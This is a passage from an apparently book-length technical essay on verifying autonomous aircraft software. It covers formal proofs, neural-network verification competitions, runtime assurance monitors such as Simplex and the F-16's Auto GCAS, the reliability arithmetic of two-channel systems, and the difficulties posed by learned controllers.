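Adding detail soon makes such a search impractical, because every extra on-off condition doubles the number of states, a problem known as state-space explosion. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for instance by recording fuel as "enough" or "not enough". *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) warns that the models used in model checking are highly abstracted and can lose details that a continuous-time simulation would keep.

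### Proofs that do not list the states

The 24-state model has another problem, which its safety property does not reveal. If two sources fail, the drone waves off, returns and waves off again forever. The property still holds because it rules out only wrong landings, and the drone never lands. The model does not represent fuel, so it cannot show the drone running short of it.

Theorem proving can deal with fuel without listing every possible amount. People write a mathematical argument, often with help from software, and a program checks each step. Suppose a landing attempt uses at most 300 kilograms of fuel and the drone needs 900 to reach an airfield on land. The designers add a rule that the drone may begin an attempt only if it has at least 1,200 kilograms, and must otherwise leave for land. They want to prove that it always has at least 900 kilograms when it leaves.

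The drone arrives at the ship with more than 900 kilograms of fuel. It begins an attempt only if it has at least 1,200 kilograms, and each attempt uses at most 300, so at least 900 remain. If it does not begin one, it leaves with the fuel it has, which is still at least 900. The drone therefore has at least 900 kilograms after any number of attempts. Engineers call a claim like this, which is true at the start and stays true after every attempt, an invariant. The argument depends on its two fuel figures being correct, and a strong headwind or a ship that sails away from the coast could make either of them wrong.

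Reachability analysis is designed for hybrid systems, which combine software modes with continuous motion. It calculates where a set of starting conditions could lead. Suppose a drone orders a wave-off between 20 and 22 metres above the deck while sinking at 3 to 4 metres a second, and it keeps sinking at that speed for three seconds before its engine stops the descent. In the worst case it ends at 20 − 4 × 3 = 8 metres, and in the best case at 22 − 3 × 3 = 13 metres. This single calculation covers the infinite number of wave-offs within those ranges of height and speed, none of which reaches the deck.

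The calculated set usually has to be larger than the true one, to be sure of containing it, and this can cause false alarms. Suppose another drone starts between 10 and 13 metres up and again sinks at 3 to 4 metres a second. The same method gives a range from 2 metres below the deck to 4 metres above it, so it cannot prove that the drone is safe. But the drone's speed may depend on its starting height, rising steadily from 3 metres a second at 10 metres to 4 metres a second at 13 metres. It would then always end exactly 1 metre above the deck, and the calculation would have raised a false alarm because it ignored the link between height and speed. Including such links gives a narrower range but takes more computing.

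Researchers can also combine the methods. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to verify parts of the European train control system and the safe separation of road vehicles.

### Three Rules of the Air

In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried to show that a drone's software would follow the rules that human pilots follow. They picked three rules from Britain's Rules of the Air, which ran to about 15,000 words. When two aircraft approach head-on, each must turn right. An aircraft near an airfield must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission.

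They drew up a simplified model of a drone after consulting researchers at BAE Systems. A program called the Executive made the decisions, while other programs simulated the sensors, the navigation system and air traffic control. The sensor and navigation programs could raise an alert at any moment, so the checker examined the possible orders of events, not just the likely ones. All three rules held, and each check took milliseconds.

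Webster and colleagues then rewrote the Executive as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The agent had 44 plans, and checking one rule now took minutes or hours. They planted a mistake by removing the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so that the drone would turn right to avoid an oncoming aircraft and then left to follow its route. The model checker found the conflict. It resembles the interactions that cause emergent behaviour, because each turn was reasonable by itself. However, the researchers knew about the mistake and had already written the rule that it would break.

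Next they changed the drone so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft showed signs of turning to its own left, because turning right, as the rule requires, would make a collision more likely. The drone no longer satisfied the original property, even though its designers thought it was safer, so they replaced that property with separate ones for the other aircraft's possible intentions. A model checker can determine whether a program satisfies a property, but when it doesn't, people have to decide whether to change the program or the property.

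These properties also concern what the Executive believes. The first requires that whenever the Executive believes an object is approaching, it also believes it is heading right. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the Executive doesn't believe anything is approaching, so the property holds even if the two aircraft collide.

By 2014 the project had grown to 23 properties. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues added rules, such as checking the fuel before taxiing, from interviews with experts. Their tool checked the agent program itself rather than a separate model that might not match the code.

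The proof relied on three assumptions: that the sensors were accurate, that the route planner produced routes clear of other aircraft, and that the flight controls carried out each command correctly. If an engineer were 98 per cent sure of each assumption, and the assumptions were independent, the probability that all three held would be about 94 per cent. The proof alone could not justify more confidence than that in the real drone.

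Three different rules about collisions became the same formula. It requires that if the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula sets no deadline, so a switch that came a minute too late would satisfy it. A collision-avoidance rule clearly needs a time limit, and Sogokon and colleagues describe logics that can state one.

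The project caught one fault that nobody had planted. A version of the Executive failed one of the requirements, and Webster and colleagues traced the error, corrected it and ran the check again.

They also checked that the drone would stay at least 500 feet from another aircraft, which required a model with real distances. The model had a single intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude. They first checked one encounter, in which the drone detected the intruder at 20,000 feet, then reduced the detection range to about 16,700 feet in one-metre steps, which gave 1,001 cases. The check included every step of each encounter, but the proof did not cover detection ranges between those values or intruders that climbed or turned. The result is modest for the effort, and closer to thorough testing than to a proof about every encounter.

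### ACAS X and HACMS

Researchers had meanwhile applied proof to larger aviation projects. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and co-authors published a study of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Sogokon and colleagues cite the study as an example of formally verified collision avoidance.

Jeannin's team modelled each encounter as a hybrid system and used theorem proving to establish the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice would prevent a near mid-air collision. The result depended on precise assumptions about how the pilot would respond and how the other aircraft would move. The team then compared these regions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the two conflicted. Unlike the stress testing described earlier, which found particular encounters that went wrong, the proof also showed where the advice was safe, as long as the assumptions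 held.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) in the 2010s to protect vehicles from hackers. Its teams worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. The helicopter's software included seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Researchers had proved that seL4's code does only what its specification allows, assuming that the processor works as documented and that certain parts outside the proof are correct. Testers acting as attackers were given control of one section of the helicopter's software but could not reach the rest.

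That achievement helps with one cause of emergent behaviour, because a kernel of this kind closes off routes by which programs could affect each other by accident. It leaves open the routes that the designers intended, so two programs that correctly exchange permitted messages can still send the drone round in circles. seL4 is also much smaller, with roughly 10,000 lines of code compared with the X-47B's 3.5 million. Later work, including *Integrated Modeling, Verification, and Code Generation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024), still uses HACMS as a reference point.

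### Proofs about neural networks

Developers of ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, explored using neural networks to choose the advice, so the proof methods had to deal with software that nobody had written by hand. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the result. The usual function, ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero. No line of such a program is an instruction to turn right, so an engineer cannot check the program by reading it.

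Verification tools instead calculate bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units. The first unit gives x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The second gives −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The output is their sum, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a simple calculation allows an output of up to 2 and cannot prove the property. It ignores the fact that the two units are never positive together, just as the drone calculation ignored the link between height and speed.

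The tool can now split the range at zero. The first unit gives zero for negative x and the second gives zero for positive x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property. This approach is called branch and bound. Every unit might need such a split, so a network with 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ branches. Good tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds.

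An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, within which the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven competing tools and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks.

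| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The drone's motion stays stable within a set region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about collision advice |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays correct after tiny changes to a picture |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | The output stays close to a simpler formula |
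| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays correct after changes to one or more pixels |

The table shows what the organisers set, whether or not any tool solved it. Parameter counts can also be misleading. The 138-million-parameter classifier is in the competition because each of its problems concerns only one picture and small changes to it, not every possible picture. The transformers, a type of network used in large AI models, are far smaller than commercial ones. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and these ones label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

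ACAS Xu has only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's position, so researchers can state rules that cover large ranges of input values. When researchers first checked these rules, some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

In the 2026 report, co-author Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both years, on six image classifiers he had trained to be verifiable. He allowed it up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and about 5 per cent remained unsolved. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but for only 66 per cent could the tool prove that the label would stay correct whenever no pixel changed by more than about 0.8 per cent of the brightness range. The pictures were small, and an aircraft that used a camera to find the deck would have to cope with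 rain, glare and a moving ship.

The tools can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Some problems contain a counterexample that ordinary searches tend to miss, included to catch tools that report false proofs. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. An aircraft authority would want an independent check of any proof that tool produced, though its origin is no reason to reject its answers.

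Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while a computer rounds every calculation. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because the old ones could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample that relied on the permitted rounding error.

### Keeping the decisions small

Michael Fisher, who worked with Webster on the Rules of the Air, proposes designing the aircraft so that a separate rational agent, small enough to verify, makes the important high-level decisions, such as whether to land or divert. Ordinary flight controls steer the aircraft, and other programs plan the routes. The agent chooses among those plans, so the checker does not have to explore every position of every control surface.

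In an interview with Muehlhauser (*Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*), Fisher said that an agent's rules stay fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but the methods of proof do not scale as well. He wants to keep the agent as small as possible because "any verification of very large agents is likely to be infeasible". He hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could do what might take 100,000 nodes in another kind of system. His caution is consistent with the 2011 study, in which checking 44 plans could take hours per rule.

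*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general framework with three layers and discussed how regulators might assess each. The X-47B had a decision-making layer above its autopilot, so its design was at least broadly similar. There is no public information on whether that layer was small or simple enough for a model checker.

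The proposal is sensible, and it would make mistakes such as the missing priority between avoidance and navigation much easier to find. It helps less with behaviour that arises between the layers, because an agent can choose correctly among three bad plans or respond correctly to a situation that does not exist. On Flight 72 the stall protection responded correctly to a stall that was not happening, and a verified agent with the same false reading could have done the same. Somebody would also have to prove that the agent's beliefs are accurate enough, which means analysing the sensors, the filters and their timing.

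### What nobody can write down

All these methods need a precisely stated property to prove, and writing one is difficult even when everybody knows roughly what it should require. Sogokon and colleagues describe a German traffic rule that nobody may be "endangered" during overtaking, which researchers had to turn into exact distances before they could reason about it. The driving-technology company Mobileye formally defined "reasonable care", and critics replied that a car could satisfy the definition and still have accidents, as long as it was not to blame for them. In aviation, some rules refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and these have no formal version yet.

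A proof cannot establish "no emergent behaviour", because a property has to sort behaviours into permitted and forbidden ones using quantities in the model, such as height, mode or fuel. Whether somebody foresaw a behaviour is a fact about the designers, not part of the aircraft's state. Two identical drones could make the same turn, and it could surprise one design team but be routine to the other. Nor can the designers list every surprise in advance, because they would have foreseen any behaviour they listed. A proof therefore excludes only the behaviours that its property describes, so the 24-state drone that never lands wrongly may still circle for ever.

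One might try to specify everything the aircraft is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else. The seL4 researchers did this for their kernel, and their proof rules out any coding error that would make the kernel violate its specification, including errors nobody had thought of. But the specification for a whole aircraft would be enormous, and its rules could interact, as the circling drone's two rules did.

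A better reply is that a property can be broad. The fuel invariant required only that the drone always keep enough fuel to reach land. It therefore ruled out every way of running short at the ship, whether through circling, radio interference, failed navigation sources or a cause nobody had imagined. Engineers can do the same with position, speed and distance from other aircraft by defining a safe region of states and proving that no step from inside the region leads out of it. The proof then covers a strange turn caused by two late messages as well as one caused by a wrong number, provided that the model allows for both.

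Ladner and colleagues include a set of neural-network problems called cersyve, in which tools must prove that a controlled system that starts in its safe region never leaves it. The proof must cover every state within stated bounds. The systems are far simpler than a carrier aircraft, with two to six state variables and networks of only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but this is the right kind of property to prove.

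I think this reply succeeds against the claim that proof can exclude only behaviours somebody has already imagined.

It works less well against harms that the region's variables do not describe, such as a drone that keeps its distance but sends its position to the wrong ship.

Landing also makes any safe region harder to define. A rule that the drone must stay at least 50 metres above the surface would prevent it from ever landing, so the designers have to add an exception for approaches. The proof then depends on how the software detects that the exception applies. The Watchkeeper drones crashed because their software wrongly registered a landing, and a safe region whose limits relaxed at that moment would not have protected them.

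The aircraft's surroundings are the hardest part to bound. The Global Hawk lost in March 1999 crashed after acting on a termination signal from a base in another state. An engineer could have correctly proved beforehand that the aircraft would end its flight only on receiving a valid command. To exclude the crash, the model would have needed to include a second transmitter, or at least a signal that could arrive at any time from anywhere. Engineers can often make a model more general by letting messages arrive in any order or winds take any value up to a limit. The more they allow, the more unexpected events the proof covers, but the harder it is to complete. If they allow too much, the property becomes false, because no aircraft can stay in its safe region if the wind can be infinitely strong.

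A complete proof that a behaviour cannot occur is probably not feasible for software as large as the X-47B's. Engineers may have more success with a small, separate program that keeps the aircraft inside its permitted region during flight, since they would then have to prove much less about the rest of the software.

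## Limiting what the aircraft can do in flight

Engineers who add such a program have to show that unexpected behaviour in the complex flight software cannot carry the aircraft past a stated limit, such as a minimum height or the edge of a test range. They no longer have to show that the software is free of such behaviour. The software may turn the aircraft the wrong way after two late messages, but the added program ends the turn before the aircraft leaves the range. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the checking continues during flight.

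### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), researchers first proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers and to update control software on a running system. It has four elements:

- The complex controller normally flies the aircraft. It can be a large program, a neural network or even a person.
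- The runtime monitor measures the aircraft's condition, for example its height and speed.
- The switching rule states when the complex controller must lose control.
- The backup controller is simple and trusted, and brings the aircraft back to safety.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, runs alongside the 777's complex controller and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

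The main attraction is that engineers have to prove much less. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the proof about the monitor and backup does not become harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A software update can, however, make earlier test flights worthless as evidence about the complex controller. Diana Spears, who has worked on verifying software that learns, told Muehlhauser that she had come to favour checks during operation because formal methods are hard to scale to complex real-world problems. She also wanted shutoff mechanisms kept separate from the autonomous system's controls.

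### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor that waits until the aircraft breaks a limit is useless. Suppose a drone must stay above a certain height, its floor, and is descending at 60 metres a second. The monitor and backup controller need 0.5 seconds to respond, after which the backup can accelerate the drone upwards at 20 m/s². The drone loses 60 × 0.5 = 30 metres during the delay and 60² / (2 × 20) = 90 metres while the backup stops the descent, or 120 metres in all. For a descent speed v, a delay t and an upward acceleration a, the loss is

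vt + v²/(2a).

The monitor must therefore act at least 120 metres above the floor, plus the largest possible error in the measured height. If the altimeter can read 10 metres too high, the threshold is 130 metres above the floor. Doubling the delay would add 30 metres to the threshold, while doubling only the descent speed would add 300 metres.

Even this threshold is too low if the descent can steepen during the delay. The guarantee has to hold whatever the complex controller does, and for half a second that controller can still push the nose down. If it accelerates the drone downwards at 10 m/s², the drone will be sinking at 65 metres a second when the backup takes over, and will lose about 137 metres instead of 120. A banked drone also has to roll level before it can pull up, and if it is sinking at 60 metres a second, it loses another 60 metres for each second it spends rolling.

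At 100 metres above its minimum altitude, the drone in the original example has not broken any limit, but nothing on board can now stop it from doing so. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the smaller set from which the aircraft can keep satisfying it. The switching rule must keep the aircraft inside the smaller set.

Engineers can calculate, before flight, the set of states from which the aircraft can recover safely. This leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the calculation is very difficult for a complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the computer can repeatedly simulate the recovery from the aircraft's present position and start it when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Longer predictions tend to be less accurate. The recovery must also end in a condition that the aircraft can maintain. A small helicopter can land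 and stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft may have to fly in a circle, which is safe only until its fuel runs low.

Normally engineers must also prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Engineers must then trust the checks and the model of the aircraft's motion that the checks use, instead of the backup.

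### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

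In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. During development, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.18 per cent per recovery, if the test dives resembled real emergencies. AFRL also states that the system can prevent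 98 per cent of the F-16's fatal flights into the ground, but this is a developer's estimate, not a count from service.

The saves are strong evidence that the design works, because most of those aircraft would probably have crashed without it. They do not show how often the system intervened needlessly, and AFRL gives no figure for this. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the developers set a standard for needless interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 60 metres a second, 1.5 seconds is 90 metres, so the invented drone's monitor could act between 120 and 210 metres above the floor without being too late or, by the pilots'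 standard, too early.

One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. That restriction is reasonable for a fighter with a pilot, but landing and refuelling were among the main things the X-47B was built to demonstrate.

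### A standard for runtime assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the Simplex idea into requirements for aircraft makers, mainly those who build drones. ASTM, an international standards body, lists this edition, F3269-21, as active. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data for invalid values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, before the monitor uses it. The input manager must also check whether independent measurements agree.

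The designer must work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where a backup can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on the system only where both are possible. If the invented drone's monitor works at any height but its backup needs 130 metres to recover, the drone has no protection below 130 metres. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches between the main controller and the backup.

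Several other points are recommendations, including a stated limit on false alarms and measures to prevent rapid switching back and forth. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex controller. The standard leaves the choice of limits to the designer and the required rigour to a separate safety assessment, so an aircraft can meet the standard and still have a badly chosen limit.

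### Watching for hesitation

A height limit gives warning only when the aircraft is already close to danger. Some researchers are trying to get earlier warning from the drone's behaviour. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 flights with PX4, an open-source autopilot, and arranged obstacles to be hard to avoid. They use "uncertainty" to mean steering commands that are inconsistent over a short period, as when a drone turns towards one side of an obstacle and then the other.

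The monitor Superialist uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. The network reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large error indicates that the drone is behaving unusually. Superialist identified inconsistent steering with up to 96 per cent precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and up to 93 per cent recall (the share of cases it caught). On average, the first warning came about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle.

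It was less successful at predicting danger. Its precision was at most 74 per cent and its recall at most 87 per cent, so at least a quarter of its alarms were false and it missed at least one unsafe state in eight. Part of the problem is that 11 to 36 per cent of unsafe states, depending on the dataset, came without any significant sign of uncertainty beforehand.

False alarms would probably be a larger problem in ordinary flight, where danger is rarer than in simulations designed to cause it. Suppose a monitor catches 87 per cent of dangerous minutes and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe ones. If half of all minutes are dangerous, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct, but the share falls to less than 2 per cent if only one minute in 1,000 is dangerous. Such a monitor could reasonably prompt a drone to slow down or alert its operator, but the drone would still need a firm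 limit as a backup.

### What a nearly faultless monitor adds

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculated how much reliability a simple protective system can add to a complex one. The work began with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was faultless. The other was simple and hard-wired, so it was at least plausible to claim that its design had no faults.

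A demand is an occasion on which the system must act to prevent harm. Let p_A be the probability that the complex part fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple part is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

probability that the whole system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system fails only if both parts fail on the same demand, which can happen only if the simple part is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect simple part fails whenever the complex part does. Whether the simple part contains a fault is fixed before the demand arrives and is the same for every demand. If p_A is known, learning whether that fault exists does not change the chance that the complex part fails on this demand, so the probability that the complex part fails can be multiplied by the probability that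 the simple part is imperfect.

Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two complex programs to get the chance that both fail at once, because both tend to fail on the same hard cases, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

For example, suppose tests support a failure probability of one in 1,000 for an aircraft's complex controller, and analysis supports a one in 100 chance that its monitor is imperfect. The bound is their product, one in 100,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 failure-free demands to support the controller's figure at 95 per cent confidence, but about 300,000 to support the combined figure directly. Littlewood and Rushby would add an allowance for causes that affect both parts, such as a misunderstood requirement. An allowance of one in 100,000 would bring the total to about two in 100,000.

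An aircraft flies continuously, so the bound can also be stated as a failure rate. If the complex controller would break a limit once in 10,000 hours, and the chance that the monitor is imperfect is one in 1,000, the combined failure rate is at most once in 10 million hours. But suppose faults in shared sensors would make both fail once in a million hours. The total is then about 1.1 failures per million hours, and the monitor reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 90 instead of 1,000.

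The result depends on demanding assumptions:

- "Perfect" means that the monitor never allows the harm that matters, which is more than meeting its written specification.
- On an aircraft, the simple part has to include the switch and the backup controller, since a correct alarm does nothing if the recovery fails.
- The tests of the complex controller must resemble real use.
- The assessor needs a defensible value for p_B. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing them.

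If the monitor fails once in testing, it is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the controller's own failure probability.

An assessor's doubts about p_A and p_B can also be linked. If the controller fails, the assessor may suspect that its designers misunderstood a requirement that also shaped the monitor. Littlewood and Povyakalo allow for this by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident of the same for p_B, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a simple part that is only "quasi-perfect".

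### Interventions that nobody needed

The multiplication does not apply to false activation, because only the monitor can activate needlessly. A better complex controller therefore does not reduce this risk. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false activation by multiplying the chance that the monitor has a fault that could cause it by how often such a fault would trigger the monitor, then adding an allowance for shared equipment. If the chance is one in 1,000 and the fault would trigger the monitor once in 100 hours, the first part of the bound is one false activation in 100,000 hours.

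Whether a needless intervention is acceptable depends on what it does. A needless wave-off may only waste some fuel and time, or it may take the drone into other traffic. Engineers cannot make the monitor safer simply by lowering its threshold for intervening, because more interventions create more opportunities for harm.

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor that checked data from one of the aircraft's electronic systems treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as evidence of a fault. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the displays.

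Even a correct proof that this monitor met its specification would not have helped, because the limit was wrong. Designers had assumed that such a roll rate was implausible, but a stall caused it.

### Shared parts and new interactions

A monitor can also fail because it depends on the same information as the complex controller. If the invented drone's altimeter reads 200 metres too high, a monitor set to act 130 metres above the floor will not act until the drone is 70 metres below it. A second copy of the monitor would not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this vulnerability.

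Bad data can make a protective system dangerous, as happened with the stall protection on Qantas Flight 72. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a sign that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even where other parts have diverse backups. Auto GCAS checks the equipment it relies on and does not activate if any of it has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A detected fault therefore leaves the pilot without its protection.

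Shared logic caused trouble on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They argue that a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks could have given a much earlier warning with little risk of false alarms.

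Switching between the complex controller and the backup can itself create emergent behaviour. Suppose the complex controller's route passes below the drone's minimum height. The backup pulls the drone up and returns control, the complex controller dives towards its route again, and the cycle continues until fuel runs low. Every part has met its specification, and the drone has never gone below its minimum height. The designers can stop the cycle by letting the backup keep control until an operator releases it. But the backup may then have to navigate, avoid traffic and land, which makes it more complex and weakens any claim that it is faultless.

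### The last seconds of a carrier landing

Runtime assurance requires a safe alternative to what the complex controller is doing, and late in a carrier approach there is sometimes none. In the last few metres, a wave-off comes too late to prevent touchdown. The drone may still be able to take off again if the deck is clear, as the X-47B did in its touch-and-goes, but if a vehicle has just moved into the landing area, neither continuing nor climbing is safe.

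The engine and the drone's momentum cause this gap, so a faster monitor cannot remove it. The monitor can only check beforehand that the deck, the navigation sources and the aircraft are fit for the next few seconds, and order a wave-off if they are not, while there is still room. The crew then has to keep the deck clear. Public descriptions do not show whether the X-47B had a separate monitor of this kind. Its wave-off in July 2013 happened too early in the approach to be evidence about the final seconds.

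### Harms without a physical limit

Height, speed and distance make good limits because a simple program can calculate them from a few measurements. On an armed successor to the X-47B, however, one of the worst possible harms would be attacking the wrong target, and no physical quantity distinguishes a military lorry from an ambulance. A monitor could prevent the drone from releasing a weapon outside a marked area or without a person's approval. These limits are useful, but an ambulance can be inside the area, and the person may approve an attack because the drone has described the target wrongly.

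A monitor that had to recognise the target would need cameras, image-recognition software and some knowledge of the circumstances, so it might be as complex as the controller it checks. If nobody can plausibly claim that the monitor is faultless, p_B must be taken as 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound is then no better than for the controller alone. The monitor might still catch some of the controller's mistakes, but engineers would have to measure how often both make the same ones.

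Before it releases a weapon, the drone has a simple fallback, because it can usually hold its fire. The difficulty is writing a switching rule that detects when it should.

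## Learned controllers and aircraft that act together

Engineers wrote the rules that the X-47B followed. Some later military aircraft have flown under learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training instead. A runtime monitor can limit a learned controller as it would any other, but engineers still need to know what the aircraft may do within those limits, and this is harder to find out when the controller is learned.

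### What training changes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and earns points for good results. After each batch of attempts, a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights so that actions that earned more points become more likely. Engineers choose the scoring rules, the simulator and the procedure, and the resulting weights determine what the aircraft does.

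As with the ACAS Xu networks, nobody can work out the learned rule by reading the weights, so engineers have to test the network or, if it is small enough, prove limits on its outputs.

Small changes in a learned controller's input can also have large effects, as they can in hand-written software. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the example of a light that is green above 50 per cent and red otherwise, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50. The usual fix is hysteresis, a gap between the two switching points, so that the light might turn green at 55 per cent and red again only at 45. Engineers can add this gap because they know where the threshold is, but a learned controller may have thresholds that nobody chose and that engineers may not know about.

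Retraining a controller to fix a fault in one situation can change its behaviour in very different ones. Suppose a very simple learned controller sets a drone's rate of descent by multiplying its height by one weight, 0.1. The drone descends at 1 metre a second at a height of 10 metres and at 6 metres a second at 60 metres. Testers decide that 1 metre a second is too slow at 10 metres and retrain the controller on that case until it gives 1.5. The weight is now 0.15, so the drone descends at 9 metres a second at 60 metres. In a hand-written program, the engineers could have added a line that applied only below 20 metres.

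A real network has many more weights, so the side effects are usually smaller and harder to predict. Engineers can limit them by including old cases in the retraining, but this protects only the behaviour they thought to include.

### Controllers that stop learning and controllers that don't

Engineers can freeze a learned controller before flight by fixing its weights. A frozen network is normally deterministic, so engineers can replay a failure, and every flight adds evidence about the same program. A controller that keeps learning in service may handle damage or weather that its designers did not foresee, but its past flights are evidence about slightly different versions of the program.

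Suppose a controller updates itself after every flight and has made 100 flights without a failure. If nothing is known about how its versions relate, the record amounts to one flight by each of 100 different programs. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure-free flight limits a program's failure rate only to below 95 per cent, whereas 100 by an unchanged controller would limit it to below about 3 per cent. The single-flight limit is too pessimistic if each update is small and harmless, but somebody has to show that the updates meet that condition.

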